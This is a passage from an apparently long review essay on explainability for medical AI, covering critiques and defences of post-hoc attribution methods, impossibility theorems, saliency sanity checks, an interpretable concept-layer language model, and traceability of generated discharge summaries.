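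Rudin also argues that an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, so users can trust neither the explanations nor the black box. That conclusion seems hasty, since doctors rely on tests with known error rates, and *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues that explanations can be valuable without replicating the model's reasoning. But the 90% figure may overstate how often the explanations are right, because it only measures whether the two models give the same output, and a surrogate can match an output for the wrong reason.

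### The right output for the wrong reason

Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

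A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a risk score depends only on age: it is 8 at age 20, 2 at age 40 and 2 at age 60. In the data, everyone aged 20 or 60 belongs to group A, and everyone aged 40 belongs to group B. Consider the linear surrogate

$$g = 8-0.15\times\text{age}+3\times a,$$

where $a$ is 1 for members of group A and 0 for everyone else. It reproduces all three scores exactly, so its fidelity on these data is perfect. Yet it adds 3 points for membership of a group that the original score never uses. A straight line in age cannot bend at 40, and group membership makes up the difference.

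Methods that delete parts of a prompt mostly avoid this mistake. ContextCite keeps or removes each sentence independently at random, so the sentences are uncorrelated in its sample even if they always appear together in real records. With enough random deletions, a sentence that doesn't affect the model's output gets a weight close to zero. ESCI is more prone to the mistake because its surrogate learns mainly from existing prompts and responses, without deleting anything.

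A heat map can also be accurate but give the user too little information. Rudin shows two heat maps for an image classifier given a picture of a dog, one for the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and one for the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The two look essentially the same, because they show which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them. Researchers who publish only the map for the correct label hide this problem.

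The same thing could happen with text. In the summary that called a patient's aortic stenosis "moderate" when the note had "severe", the highlights for both words might fall on the same cardiology sentence. A clinician who wanted to know why the model produced "moderate" rather than "severe" would need attribution scores for the difference between the two words' log-probabilities.

Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations. For high-stakes decisions, she would replace the black box with an interpretable model, and she calls it a myth that this must reduce accuracy. According to Rudin, a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed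 dataset, and interpreting the results helped her team find errors in the data.

These examples all use structured data, or data that analysts have turned into meaningful columns. No short list of rules can turn a week of hospital notes into a discharge summary. Rudin's advice is therefore useful for drafted text only if someone can build a generative model that is itself interpretable.

### Reasons after the fact

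Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, make a similar criticism of medical devices. They discuss predictive models, such as those used for image recognition and genetic prediction, not models that generate text. They point out that an interpretable model explains an output with the same function that produced it, while a post hoc method supplies a rationale afterwards. Such rationales are "not necessarily the actual reasons" for the prediction. They call the apparent benefit "fool's gold" because doctors may wrongly believe they understand the device. *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), a commentary on the article, adds that the black box still makes the decision, whatever the explanation looks like.

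Whether an explanation of a discharge summary is a rationalisation depends on the method. The term fits a similarity link well, but it fits a deletion score less well, because the score measures a real causal effect on the probability of the sentence. A deletion score becomes a rationalisation when someone presents it as a reason for the sentence.

Babic and colleagues also object that explanations lack robustness, according to a summary in the trade publication HealthExec. If a few pixels change, the explanation may change completely, and even an expert may be unable to justify the difference. This gives a doctor good reason to be suspicious, but it doesn't prove the explanation is wrong, because the model itself can respond abruptly to a small change, and a faithful explanation would then change abruptly too. Finding out which has happened requires testing the model near both inputs.

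Not all critics conclude that medicine must give up black boxes. In *The Problem of Insincere, Post-Hoc AI Explanations*, a review of a later article by Babic and Cohen, Price (2025) says that people need to understand decisions where procedural justice or democratic freedom is at stake. He suggests that many medical systems may instead be cases where better performance is worth some loss of understanding.

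### What the impossibility theorems prove

The arguments so far do not rule out that a better attribution method might solve the problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that a large family of methods, those that are both complete and linear, cannot solve it for every model. Completeness, as before, means that the scores account for the whole difference from the baseline. Linearity means that if one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the sums of their scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

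Models that respond in opposite ways to a small change in an input can still receive the same attribution score for it. In an invented example, two models predict a patient's risk from a single input, the drug dose, with a baseline of 0 mg and an actual dose of 10 mg. The first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 2. The second model's output rises from 0 to 3 at 8 mg, then falls, and is still falling when it reaches 2 at 10 mg. A complete method, whose scores must sum to the change in output from the baseline, gives the dose a score of 2 in both models. Integrated Gradients, for instance, subtracts the second model's fall of 1 from its rise of 3. Yet a slightly larger dose would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

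The problem extends to models with many inputs because SHAP and Integrated Gradients are linear. If a model adds a curve for the dose to a curve for the patient's age, both methods score each input from its own curve, so each score can be ambiguous in the same way.

Suppose a user has some rule for reading the scores, and on seeing these particular scores the rule answers "the output will rise" with probability $r$. The rule is right about the first model with probability $r$ and about the second with probability $1-r$. These add up to

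$$r+(1-r)=1,$$

which is also what a coin toss achieves. Since the scores are identical, no cleverer rule can do better on both models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general version for any model class that is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

They apply the result to common uses of attributions. One is recourse, where a person wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature would get them a better decision. Another is finding spurious features, where a developer checks whether the model responds to a feature that should not matter. In the dose example, a third model's output could reach 2 at 8 mg and stay there at higher doses. The dose would still get a score of 2, even though small changes around 10 mg would have no effect.

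The theorems guarantee that any rule for interpreting the scores will fail on some models, but not that a model trained on real data will be one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on classifiers and other small predictive networks, but these do not settle how often such rules would fail on a large generative model.

The ambiguity disappears if the model is linear, because its output then cannot turn downwards between 8 and 10 mg. For very small changes, the gradient at the actual input gives the right direction. A user who wants to know what happens at 11 mg can run the model at 11 mg. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task first and show that repeated model evaluations can then outperform more complex attribution methods.

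With a language model, the equivalent is to delete or rewrite a line of the record and recompute the probability. Leave-one-out scores come from this kind of test. These scores and ContextCite's LASSO weights are generally not complete, so the theorems don't cover them. Either method could still be wrong, but someone who cites the theorems against every highlight on a discharge summary is claiming more than Bilodeau and colleagues proved.

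*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, is about ranking features by importance when two of them carry nearly the same information. Two training runs may produce equally good models, one relying mostly on the first feature and the other mostly on the second. A ranking that stays the same across both models must be wrong about one of them, unless it does not rank the two features against each other. The preprint applies its proof to decision-tree ensembles and Lasso regression, not to generative models.

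This result limits general claims about a type of model. A hospital that wants to explain one sentence from one fixed model does not need the same explanation to hold for a retrained version. But it should expect the highlights to shift when the vendor updates the model, even if the summaries stay just as accurate.

### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

Another way to test an explanation method is to damage the model and see whether the explanations change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this with image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They computed heat maps for a trained network, such as Inception v3, then replaced its learned weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputed the maps at each stage. In a separate test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until these had memorized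 more than 95% of the wrong labels. If a method reflects what a network has learned, its maps should change in both tests.

When the network's weights were randomized, the maps from plain gradients changed, and so did those from GradCAM, which makes a coarser map at the last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM and Guided BackProp, failed the same test. The maps from the two guided methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that uses no trained model.

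Viewers could still make out a bird in the Integrated Gradients map after several blocks of the network were randomized. But the signs of the scores had changed, which a display of only their sizes would hide, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With a black baseline, the formula gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the network computes, so on images of handwritten digits the map shows the outline of the digit for any network.

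The choice of test images also affects the results, and it partly explains why Guided BackProp failed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. That paper used standard image collections, in which one object often fills most of the picture, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images with two objects and trained classifiers on labels that depended on only one of them. In these tests, Guided BackProp highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps differed visibly from those for a random network.

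Passing such a test is also weak evidence that a method describes the model correctly. The test can detect a method that ignores the model, but a program that turned a network's weights into meaningless numbers would still pass, because it would produce a new map for every network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The 2025 paper repeats the exercise on BERT, a language model that reads text but is not designed to generate it. It gives BERT random weights, then passes 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several components of the network's activity correlate with whether a review is positive,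 at the usual threshold of $p<0.05$. A probe (a small classifier trained on the network's internal vectors) also predicts the sentiment better than chance.

The correlations are easy to dismiss because, at that threshold, about one test in twenty succeeds by chance, and according to the paper, they would probably disappear after a standard correction. The probe is more informative. Even a random network gives the word "awful" a fairly consistent vector, so a probe can learn to associate that vector with bad reviews even though the network has not learned to use the information.

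*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a randomized copy of the network and reporting only what exceeds the randomized result. For probes, this removes some false discoveries and substantially shrinks the measured effects. The paper argues that the more serious problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same observations equally well. As evidence, it cites work in which researchers altered an image so that the heat map changed arbitrarily while the classifier's output stayed the same.

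That last example can also be read differently. Two inputs can have the same output but different gradients, just as two roads can cross at the same height but slope in different directions. The gradient map may then be accurate in both cases, and the viewer's mistake is to treat a gradient as a general account of why the network gave its answer.

None of these experiments tested feature attributions on a generative model. For text, the randomization test would probably catch some methods but be too easy for others. A leave-one-out score measures a change in the model's own output, so randomizing the weights would almost certainly alter it. Attention averages and gradient-based maps are less certain to pass. Papers on generative models sometimes criticize attributions without testing them. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (Mohammad and Bayazıt,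 2025), which studies GANs, states that LIME and SHAP often give plausible but unfaithful explanations, but it cites other work rather than running its own test. Deletion methods have a separate weakness, because a developer can build a model that behaves differently on perturbed inputs than on ordinary ones.

### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) restate the complaint about faithfulness as two testable conditions in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They work at Guide Labs, which builds inherently interpretable language models and so has an interest in the conclusion that post hoc methods are inadequate.

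Their first condition, agreement, requires the scores to predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model. Let $\Delta\ell$ be the observed change in an output token's logit after an intervention, such as hiding a word, and let $\widehat{\Delta\ell}$ be the change that the scores predict. Agreement then means

$$|\Delta\ell-\widehat{\Delta\ell}|\le\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is the error that the user is willing to accept. The other condition, validity, requires the intervention to be of a kind that the model met in training. If the model has never processed an input with a gap in it, its response to a gap may reveal little about how it uses the missing word.

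Madsen and colleagues then assign a failure to each common type of post hoc method.

| Method | Condition it breaks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients, including Integrated Gradients | Agreement | They measure sensitivity to tiny changes, but users care about removing a word or changing it substantially |
| SHAP and other perturbation methods | Validity | Zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks are unlike the training data |
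| Probes | Agreement | The model may contain information that it does not use |
| Sparse autoencoders, which break internal activity into many features | Agreement | Features that reconstruct the activity need not be the ones that cause the output |
| Reasons that a model writes for its own answer | Agreement | Training does not tie the written reasons to the computation |

The table is a useful guide to where each method is likely to go wrong, but some entries are too broad. Integrated Gradients is complete, so its scores predict the effect of removing everything at once. But they can be wrong about the effect of removing one part. In the two-drug example, they predict only half the effect of removing either drug alone. Whether a method meets the agreement condition therefore depends on which interventions the user cares about.

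The objection that perturbed inputs are invalid is stronger for some perturbations than for others. A row of zero vectors is not text, and a grey square in an X-ray looks like nothing in the training images. But a medical note with one sentence deleted usually still reads like a medical note, so it is fairly similar to the model's training data.

Madsen and colleagues accept that post hoc methods can succeed in principle, but object that ordinary training does not guarantee it. A user can partly make up for this by directly measuring how well an explanation agrees with the model's behavior. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did something close to this when they compared ContextCite's predictions with the actual effects of random deletions. Such a check covers only the deletions and the model tested.

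### A language model with a concept layer

Guide Labs' alternative is to train the model so that it meets the conditions from the start. Its demonstration is Steerling-8B, a generative language model with about 8 billion parameters. In an ordinary language model, the final layer produces a vector $h$, and the model gets the logit of each possible token $y$ by multiplying $h$ with a vector $W_y$ for that token. The numbers in $h$ have no labels. Steerling-8B has an extra layer at this point, which splits $h$ into contributions from known concepts, contributions from unknown concepts and a residual:

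$$\ell_y=\sum_i k_i\,K_i^\top W_y+\hat u^\top W_y+\varepsilon^\top W_y.$$

Here $K_i$ is a vector for known concept $i$, and $k_i$, between 0 and 1, is how active that concept is. The vector $\hat u$ combines the unknown concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Suppose the concept "anticoagulant treatment" has $k_i = 0.5$, and $K_i^\top W_y = 4$ for the token "bleeding". The concept then contributes 2 to the logit. If a user switches the concept off and leaves the other terms unchanged, the logit falls by 2, so agreement is exact for this intervention.

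The known concepts come from a system called Atlas. It uses a language model to tag passages from a large sample of documents, merges the tags into more than 33,000 concepts with names and descriptions, and trains a smaller model to label the rest of the training text. Madsen and colleagues had a language model and human raters check the labels. They counted a label as successful if it scored at least 2 out of 5 for relevance, meaning the concept was at least minimally present in the passage. They chose this low threshold to miss as few concepts as possible.

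The formula is exact by definition, because Madsen and colleagues define the residual as the part of $h$ that the concepts do not cover. The terms must therefore add up to the logit however poor the concepts are. The same subtraction would work with an ordinary language model and a list of random vectors. The explanation's value depends on how much of the logit the labelled concepts account for. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that if the residual absorbed most of the prediction, the formula would be exact but uninformative. They therefore drop the residual at random during training, which pushes the model to rely on the concepts. They also train the unknown concepts to capture what the known ones miss. A large contribution from unknown concepts would still leave a clinician without an explanation, since those concepts have no names.

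A label can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The concept's score would correctly predict the effect of switching it off, but its name would mislead the reader. The concept layer also comes after the rest of the network, so it can show that "anticoagulant treatment" raised the logit of "bleeding", but not how the network derived that concept from the patient's record. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that the entire model is understandable.

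Steerling-8B uses a change in training to link its output back to the prompt. It is a diffusion language model, not an autoregressive one. During training, a special marker replaces a random share of the tokens and the model learns to restore them, so it learns that the marker means a missing token. To score an input token, the user replaces it with the marker and measures how far the output logit falls. This replacement satisfies validity, unlike a zero vector in an ordinary model.

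The result is still a leave-one-out score, so it can miss evidence that appears more than once in the record. Steerling-8B can also retrieve training passages that resemble its output, but Madsen and colleagues describe these only as similar, not as causes of the output.

The reported drawbacks are modest. The concept layer accounts for 4% of the parameters, and Steerling-8B's benchmark results are on average within about 10% of those of similarly sized open models, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. Because the training budgets differ, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of interpretability. Madsen and colleagues therefore also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They found a small penalty that stayed constant with scale, while their measures of interpretability improved.

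All of these figures and the measures of interpretability are Guide Labs' own. The projection that the concept layer would take up less than 1% of a frontier model is extrapolated from a model with 8 billion parameters. Madsen and colleagues think that fine-tuning could give an existing model similar properties, with weaker guarantees. This fine-tuning would require access to the model's weights, which a hospital that drafts its summaries with GPT-4o does not have.

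## The case that an approximate explanation is still useful

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) argue in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* that post hoc explanations can be useful even though they do not replicate a black box's reasoning. They say these explanations can improve clinicians' functional understanding of a system, increase the combined accuracy of clinicians and AI, and help clinicians justify their decisions. On this view, a hospital that cannot retrain its vendor's model can be better off with an imperfect explanation than with none.

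Their examples are mostly classifiers, such as systems that label skin lesions or find lesions in chest X-rays. They mention generative AI only as speeding up the adoption of medical AI, so their claims may not all apply to a model that drafts discharge summaries.

### Many problems, many tools

Hatherley and colleagues reject what they call the "silver bullet" thesis, the idea that the black box problem is a single problem with a single solution. They take three ethical problems from the philosopher Maya Krishnan. A clinician who does not understand how a system reached its output may not be justified in accepting it, may be unable to detect bias in it, and may have no rational way to settle a disagreement with it. These problems can have different remedies. Information about the system's reliability is sometimes enough to justify accepting or overriding an output that nobody can explain.

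An approximate explanation can fail to replicate a model and still do a smaller job well, which is a good answer to Rudin's argument that an explanation must be wrong somewhere. But its defenders have to say what that job is. For example, if a clinician remembers a patient's aortic stenosis as severe and the model's draft has "moderate", she can settle the disagreement by opening the cardiology note. A highlight helps her if it leads her to that note, whether or not the model used the note.

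Hatherley and colleagues also concede more than their defence requires. They describe post hoc methods as reverse engineering explanations from a black box's past inputs and outputs, and when setting out the critics' case, they write that any match between an explanation and the system's reasoning is a matter of chance. That is a roughly fair description of ESCI's surrogate, but not of a leave-one-out score, which comes from new runs of the model itself.

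Hatherley (2023) had argued in *Data over dialogue* that medical machine learning was more likely to harm than to improve relationships between clinicians and patients, so the defence does not amount to general enthusiasm for medical AI.

### Useful falsehoods

Hatherley and colleagues draw on a philosophical argument that people can understand something through a false account of it. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, starts from the traditional requirement that a scientific explanation be true. Without that requirement, Ptolemy's astronomy would count as an explanation of how the planets move. Páez thinks nobody can meet the requirement for an individual decision by an opaque network, but that understanding is less demanding. An engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a collapsed bridge can come to understand why it fell, even though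 the theory is strictly false. Passengers can use a subway map that distorts distances and the positions of tunnels if the lines, stations and intersections are right.

Páez borrows the phrase "true enough" from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. A model can be true enough because it is approximately true, because its errors don't matter for its purpose, or because it fails only in cases nobody cares about.

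In the example of the two drugs and the bleeding warning, the linear surrogate is true enough for a clinician who only wants to know whether both drugs mattered. But it predicts only half of the actual fall in the warning score when aspirin is removed from the list, so a clinician who wants to know the effect of that change needs a more accurate explanation.

An engineer who uses Newtonian physics to design a bridge knows where the theory breaks down, and that the bridge is nowhere near those conditions. Surrogate models seldom come with known limits like these. LIME gives more weight to inputs near the original, but that doesn't establish how far away the fit is still reliable, which someone has to measure for each model and task.

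Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes how Shad and colleagues trained three image classifiers to sort brain scans into four stages, from no dementia to moderate dementia. Each was more than 82% accurate. LIME marked some of the same brain regions for all three, but also different additional regions for each. The classifiers may have relied on different regions, or LIME may have approximated some of them badly, and a doctor who sees one of these maps cannot tell which.

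Páez holds surrogates to this requirement too. He wants them to be as faithful as possible and "absolutely transparent about their limitations", and he cites Mittelstadt and colleagues' warning that an approximation can mislead a user who does not understand its limits. Hatherley and colleagues quote his remark about useful but false models without this condition.

Páez also gives only doubtful support to the argument from functional understanding, which means knowing how outputs vary with inputs without knowing the mechanism. He says that LIME and heat maps made by hiding parts of an image offer only this kind of understanding, and that aiming for it means partly giving up on explaining why a model does what it does. Users who change inputs and watch the outputs have little basis for expecting the pattern to continue, especially when new patients differ from past ones.

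Páez's objection seems too strict for a local explanation. If deleting the sign-out line makes the wrong discharge plan much less probable, that finding holds for that summary even if we can't explain the mechanism. It is much stronger when a clinician generalizes from that summary to the next patient's. His distinction is also hard to apply, because LIME fits an approximate model, which is the kind of tool he recommends.

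### Predicting what the model will do

One way to test functional understanding is to ask people to predict what a model will do. Hatherley and colleagues rely on *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021), which reports randomized experiments with classifiers on two prediction tasks. In one, 782 participants judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 participants judged whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of participants reported knowing more about reoffending than about forest cover.

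Each participant worked through 32 cases, making a prediction, seeing the model's prediction, and then making a final one. A control group saw no explanations. The other groups saw one of four types:

- **Feature importance**: how much each feature matters to the model in general
- **Feature contribution**: how much each feature pushed this particular prediction up or down
- **Nearest neighbours**: similar cases
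- **Counterfactuals**: changes to the case that would alter the prediction

At the end, participants answered questions testing how well they understood the model. Wang and Yin also examined whether participants recognized when the model was uncertain and whether their trust was calibrated, meaning they relied on the model when it was right and not when it was wrong.

According to Hatherley and colleagues, the study found that explanations helped people predict how the model's output would respond to changes in the input. *Are Explanations Helpful?* reports more mixed results overall. Many of the explanations achieved none of the three aims when people knew little about the subject. When people knew more, feature contribution achieved more of the aims than the other types of explanation, while counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibrated trust. *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted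 Decision Making*, an extended study with three experiments and models of two levels of complexity, found that feature contribution kept its advantage even with the complex model.

This is fairly encouraging for clinicians, since they know their subject and feature contributions are the closest of the four to the highlights on a discharge summary. But a participant who guesses a classifier's yes-or-no answer at random is right half the time, whereas nobody could guess the wording of a whole summary. A test on generated text therefore needs a narrower target.

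*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tests whether explanations help predict a model's short answers. It uses three generative language models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. Each model answered one question, and MExGen identified the sentence in the passage that had most influenced the answer. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted the same model's answer to another question about the same passage, both with and without this explanation.

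The sentence MExGen ranked highest raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 16.9 percentage points for Llama, 14.7 for Qwen and 9.9 for Mistral. A randomly chosen sentence raised it by only 4.5 points for Llama, so the ranking evidently helped. Highlighting a single word made almost no difference, changing the share by between −1.1 and 0.6 points. This matters for interface design because highlighting individual words looks more precise than highlighting whole sentences.

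The gain may not have come from understanding the model. Hong and Roth's published prompts give the predictor the questions and the model's first answer but not the passage, so the highlighted sentence also supplies part of the text that the second answer depends on. When another language model rewrote the same evidence as a fluent explanation, the gain for Llama fell from 16.9 points to 1.7, although the explanation still pointed to the same evidence. The exact wording of the passage may explain much of the original gain.

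The size of the gain also depends on the predictor. With DeepSeek-R1 instead of GPT-5-mini, the top sentence helped by only 3.9 points for Llama. Hong and Roth leave open how closely these results would match people's predictions. A clinician would also want to know how the summary would change if the record changed, but in this test the passage stayed the same and the question changed.

### Better decisions from an unfaithful explanation

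Hatherley and colleagues cite a study by Senoner and colleagues as evidence that explanations can improve accuracy. In that study, heat maps from an image classifier helped radiologists identify lung lesions. Hatherley and colleagues also acknowledge studies in which people and AI did worse with explanations than without them.

An explanation improves decisions if it helps people reject more of the model's errors without rejecting too many correct outputs. Suppose a draft summary has 100 statements, 10 of them wrong, and a clinician catches 4 of the errors without highlights. With highlights, she may catch 7 if they lead her to passages that contradict the errors, but only 1 if they make every statement look better supported. The highlights could be equally faithful to the model's computation in both cases.

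AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants matched submitted papers to suitable reviewers, using a system that scored possible matches and generated no text. Most of the participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods believed the highlighted information was helpful. They were more confident but made statistically worse decisions. The participants stood in for the conference organizers who would normally do this work, so experts might have done better.

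The clinician can check a generated statement directly against the record, which is often impossible with a classifier's risk score. A link based on similarity is often enough to take her to the right passage. If the links made the final summary more accurate, that would show they were useful, but not that they described how the model had produced its text.

### Giving reasons for a decision

Hatherley and colleagues say that a post hoc explanation can give clinicians evidence for their own decisions, particularly when combined with what Theunissen and Browning call institutional explanations. These cover how the developers designed the system, what they did to avoid bias, how they worked with its users, and why anyone should trust the developers. Hatherley and colleagues do not say that a post hoc explanation can justify the system's output.

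The institutional part may matter most. A physician who has signed a summary with the wrong final plan cannot defend it by pointing to a highlight on the sign-out line, because the note itself has to justify the plan. The attribution could still justify a closer check. If removing any one part of the record barely changes a statement's probability, and the record does not state the fact in more than one place, the physician has some reason to suspect that the model supplied it from training.

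Hatherley and colleagues also compare post hoc explanations with those of human experts. An experienced radiologist often cannot report the mental process that led her to suspect a tumour, and the reasons she gives may not match that process, but people still rely on her. Human explanations can also be biased and encourage overconfidence, so Hatherley and colleagues ask why software should have to meet a higher standard.

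The comparison shows that an explanation can be useful without faithfully describing the mechanism. When the radiologist says that the edge of a mass is irregular, a colleague can look at the edge and judge whether that supports the diagnosis. Her statement is useful evidence about the patient, even if it describes her own thinking poorly. A heat map over the same mass gives only a location, so the colleague has to supply the reason.

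It also matters that the radiologist explains her own judgment. Colleagues can question her, and if she says that irregular edges worry her, they can expect her to act on that in the next case. An attribution program's explanation doesn't bind the language model in this way, because it has no effect on the next summary the model writes.

Hatherley and colleagues describe a similar problem in a footnote about a manager who cites a lack of money when rejecting a proposal, though his real concern is his own position. Lack of money may be a good reason, but finding the money would not change his decision. Similarly, a plausible but unfaithful highlight could lead a hospital to rewrite its sign-out notes without preventing the error.

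A separate program can remove one piece of a language model's input and run the model again as often as the budget allows, whereas nobody can make a radiologist forget one observation and reread the scan. Explanations of software can reasonably be held to a higher standard than a human expert's because software is so much easier to check.

### Making the explanations safer

Hatherley and colleagues propose several safeguards against misleading explanations and overreliance, including aggregating several explanations instead of showing one. This could reduce errors that differ at random between explanations, but methods may also disagree because they measure different things. In the two-drug example, averaging a drug's Shapley value of 2 with its leave-one-out score of 4 gives 3, which is neither the drug's average contribution nor the effect of removing it. A specialist shown both scores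 would see that the drugs interact, though a busy clinician might just find them confusing.

Another safeguard is to slow users down, either with a thirty-second wait or by requiring them to make a judgment before they see the system's advice. Wang and Yin required a judgment first, so a tool that shows its answer immediately may produce worse results than theirs. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) finds the evidence unclear on whether requiring a judgment first helps. It cites an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI, which is an improvement only if they mostly disagree when the AI is wrong.

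To form a full judgment before reading a drafted discharge summary, a physician would have to write the summary, which would make the draft unnecessary. They could instead write down the final plan and the medication changes before opening the draft. That takes little time and would probably have exposed the sign-out error.

Hatherley and colleagues would also tell users how reliable the system is, what data it learned from, and in which unusual cases it is likely to fail. Páez's condition requires similar information about the explanation. A hospital could delete a sample of highlighted sentences from the record, one at a time, and report how often the statement's probability fell as much as the tool predicted. Without such figures, a clinician may know how often the summaries are wrong but not how often the highlights are.

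Another proposal is to show users several recommendations so that they have to think for themselves. This may suit generative models better than classifiers, because a language model can write a second draft from the same record by sampling again. If the two drafts give different plans, the user has reason to check them against the notes, but comparing drafts would not reveal a mistake that appears in both.

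## The case for testing and tracing outputs instead

A hospital can judge a system by its results without knowing how it produced them. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) discuss the common claim that explainable AI will win the trust of health-care workers and make systems transparent. Their title, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, suggests they doubt that current methods can do this. People who share that doubt would put more effort into validation, or measuring how often a system's outputs are right. For generated text, they would also give clinicians sources to check it against.

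### Medicines that nobody could explain

Medicine has long relied on treatments with unknown mechanisms. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain how lithium stabilizes mood. A randomized trial can show that a drug works even if nobody knows why. By the same reasoning, a hospital could rely on an opaque model that had done well in a trial.

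Convincing explanations have also led doctors to use harmful treatments. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. In one large trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A got more lung cancer and died at a higher rate, though many people had expected high-dose vitamins to prevent cancer. If doctors had required a plausible mechanism instead of a trial, they would have accepted both treatments and rejected aspirin.

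On this argument, requiring an explainable model can lead to more deaths if the opaque alternative misses fewer cancers. Regulators should instead limit each system to the tasks it has been tested on, ideally in a prospective trial against usual care, and hospitals should keep measuring its accuracy in use.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote discusses a strategy of this kind under the name reliabilism. He argues that opacity is a problem in medicine insofar as it threatens two aims: making sure a model works on new patients, and helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together. Researchers can test directly whether a model works on new patients. Finding out whether it leads to good joint decisions requires trials with clinicians, because that depends on what they do with the outputs.

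The comparison with drugs is weaker for generated text. Every aspirin tablet contains the same compound, so a trial in thousands of patients is good evidence about the next tablet. A language model writes a new summary for each patient. Its vendor may also replace the model soon after the trial ends, in which case the trial is evidence about an older version.

Validation can also measure the wrong thing. In a well-known case, researchers trained a neural network (a predictive model, not a generative one) to estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of death. It was more accurate than more transparent models, but it rated people with asthma as lower risk than other patients. Hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. The estimate was right for patients who got that care, but using it to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous.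 More accuracy tests on the same kind of records would not have revealed the danger.

Defenders of validation can reply that nobody should use a model for a decision it hasn't been tested on. That is true, but someone has to notice that predicting deaths under usual care and deciding who can go home are different tasks. Looking at how a transparent model weighs asthma is a much safer way to notice this than testing the model by discharging patients.

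### Explainability as traceability

Liu, Chen and Ko (2026), in *From principles to practice*, recommend keeping feature attributions such as SHAP values for predictive models, with a warning that these describe the model's behaviour, not causal relationships. For generative models, they think traceability is often a better form of explainability. Where feasible, each generated statement should link to an identifiable clinical source and a timestamp, and the display should distinguish text retrieved from the record from text the model composed. If the record doesn't contain enough information, refusing or asking a person for what is missing may be safer than generating a fluent answer.

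Timestamps could have helped a reviewer catch the error in the emergency summary that gave the sign-out plan as the final plan. If the sign-out entry was from 7:00 and the final plan from 11:00, a link to the sign-out entry without its time would seem to confirm the summary's statement. With the time shown, a reviewer who knows that the patient left at noon has a reason to look for a later entry.

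Separating retrieved text from composed text is useful because they need different checks. A reader can look up "Potassium 5.9 on Tuesday" in the record, but "High potassium resolved with treatment" describes a trend and attributes it to the treatment, and there may be no note that does either.

Liu and colleagues offer a specification but do not test whether traceability makes care safer. They illustrate it with two dialysis services at Chi Mei Medical Center in Taiwan. The generative service has supported physicians on their rounds since April 2024, but it has not undergone prospective clinical validation. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the hospital uses every recommended control.

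Babu, Nehemiah and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, also treat source links as a form of explainability. They rate the explainability of general language models in clinical use as "very low". They rate retrieval-augmented models, which search guidelines or records and add the passages they find to the prompt, as "moderate" because of source attribution. Retrieval makes the text easier to check, provided that the search finds the right passages, but it does not make the model's own computation easier to follow.

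### A correct source that the model did not use

A passage can support a sentence without having caused the model to write it. Suppose a patient's record gives the same warfarin dose in Monday's admission list and in a pharmacist's note from Wednesday. A language model writes "takes warfarin 5 mg daily" in the discharge summary, and the system links the sentence to the pharmacist's note. A clinician opens the note and finds that dose. To test which passage influenced the model, someone then deletes each one in turn and recomputes the probability of the sentence, much as ContextCite does.

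| Record given to the model | Probability of the sentence |
|---|---|
| Complete record | 0.90 |
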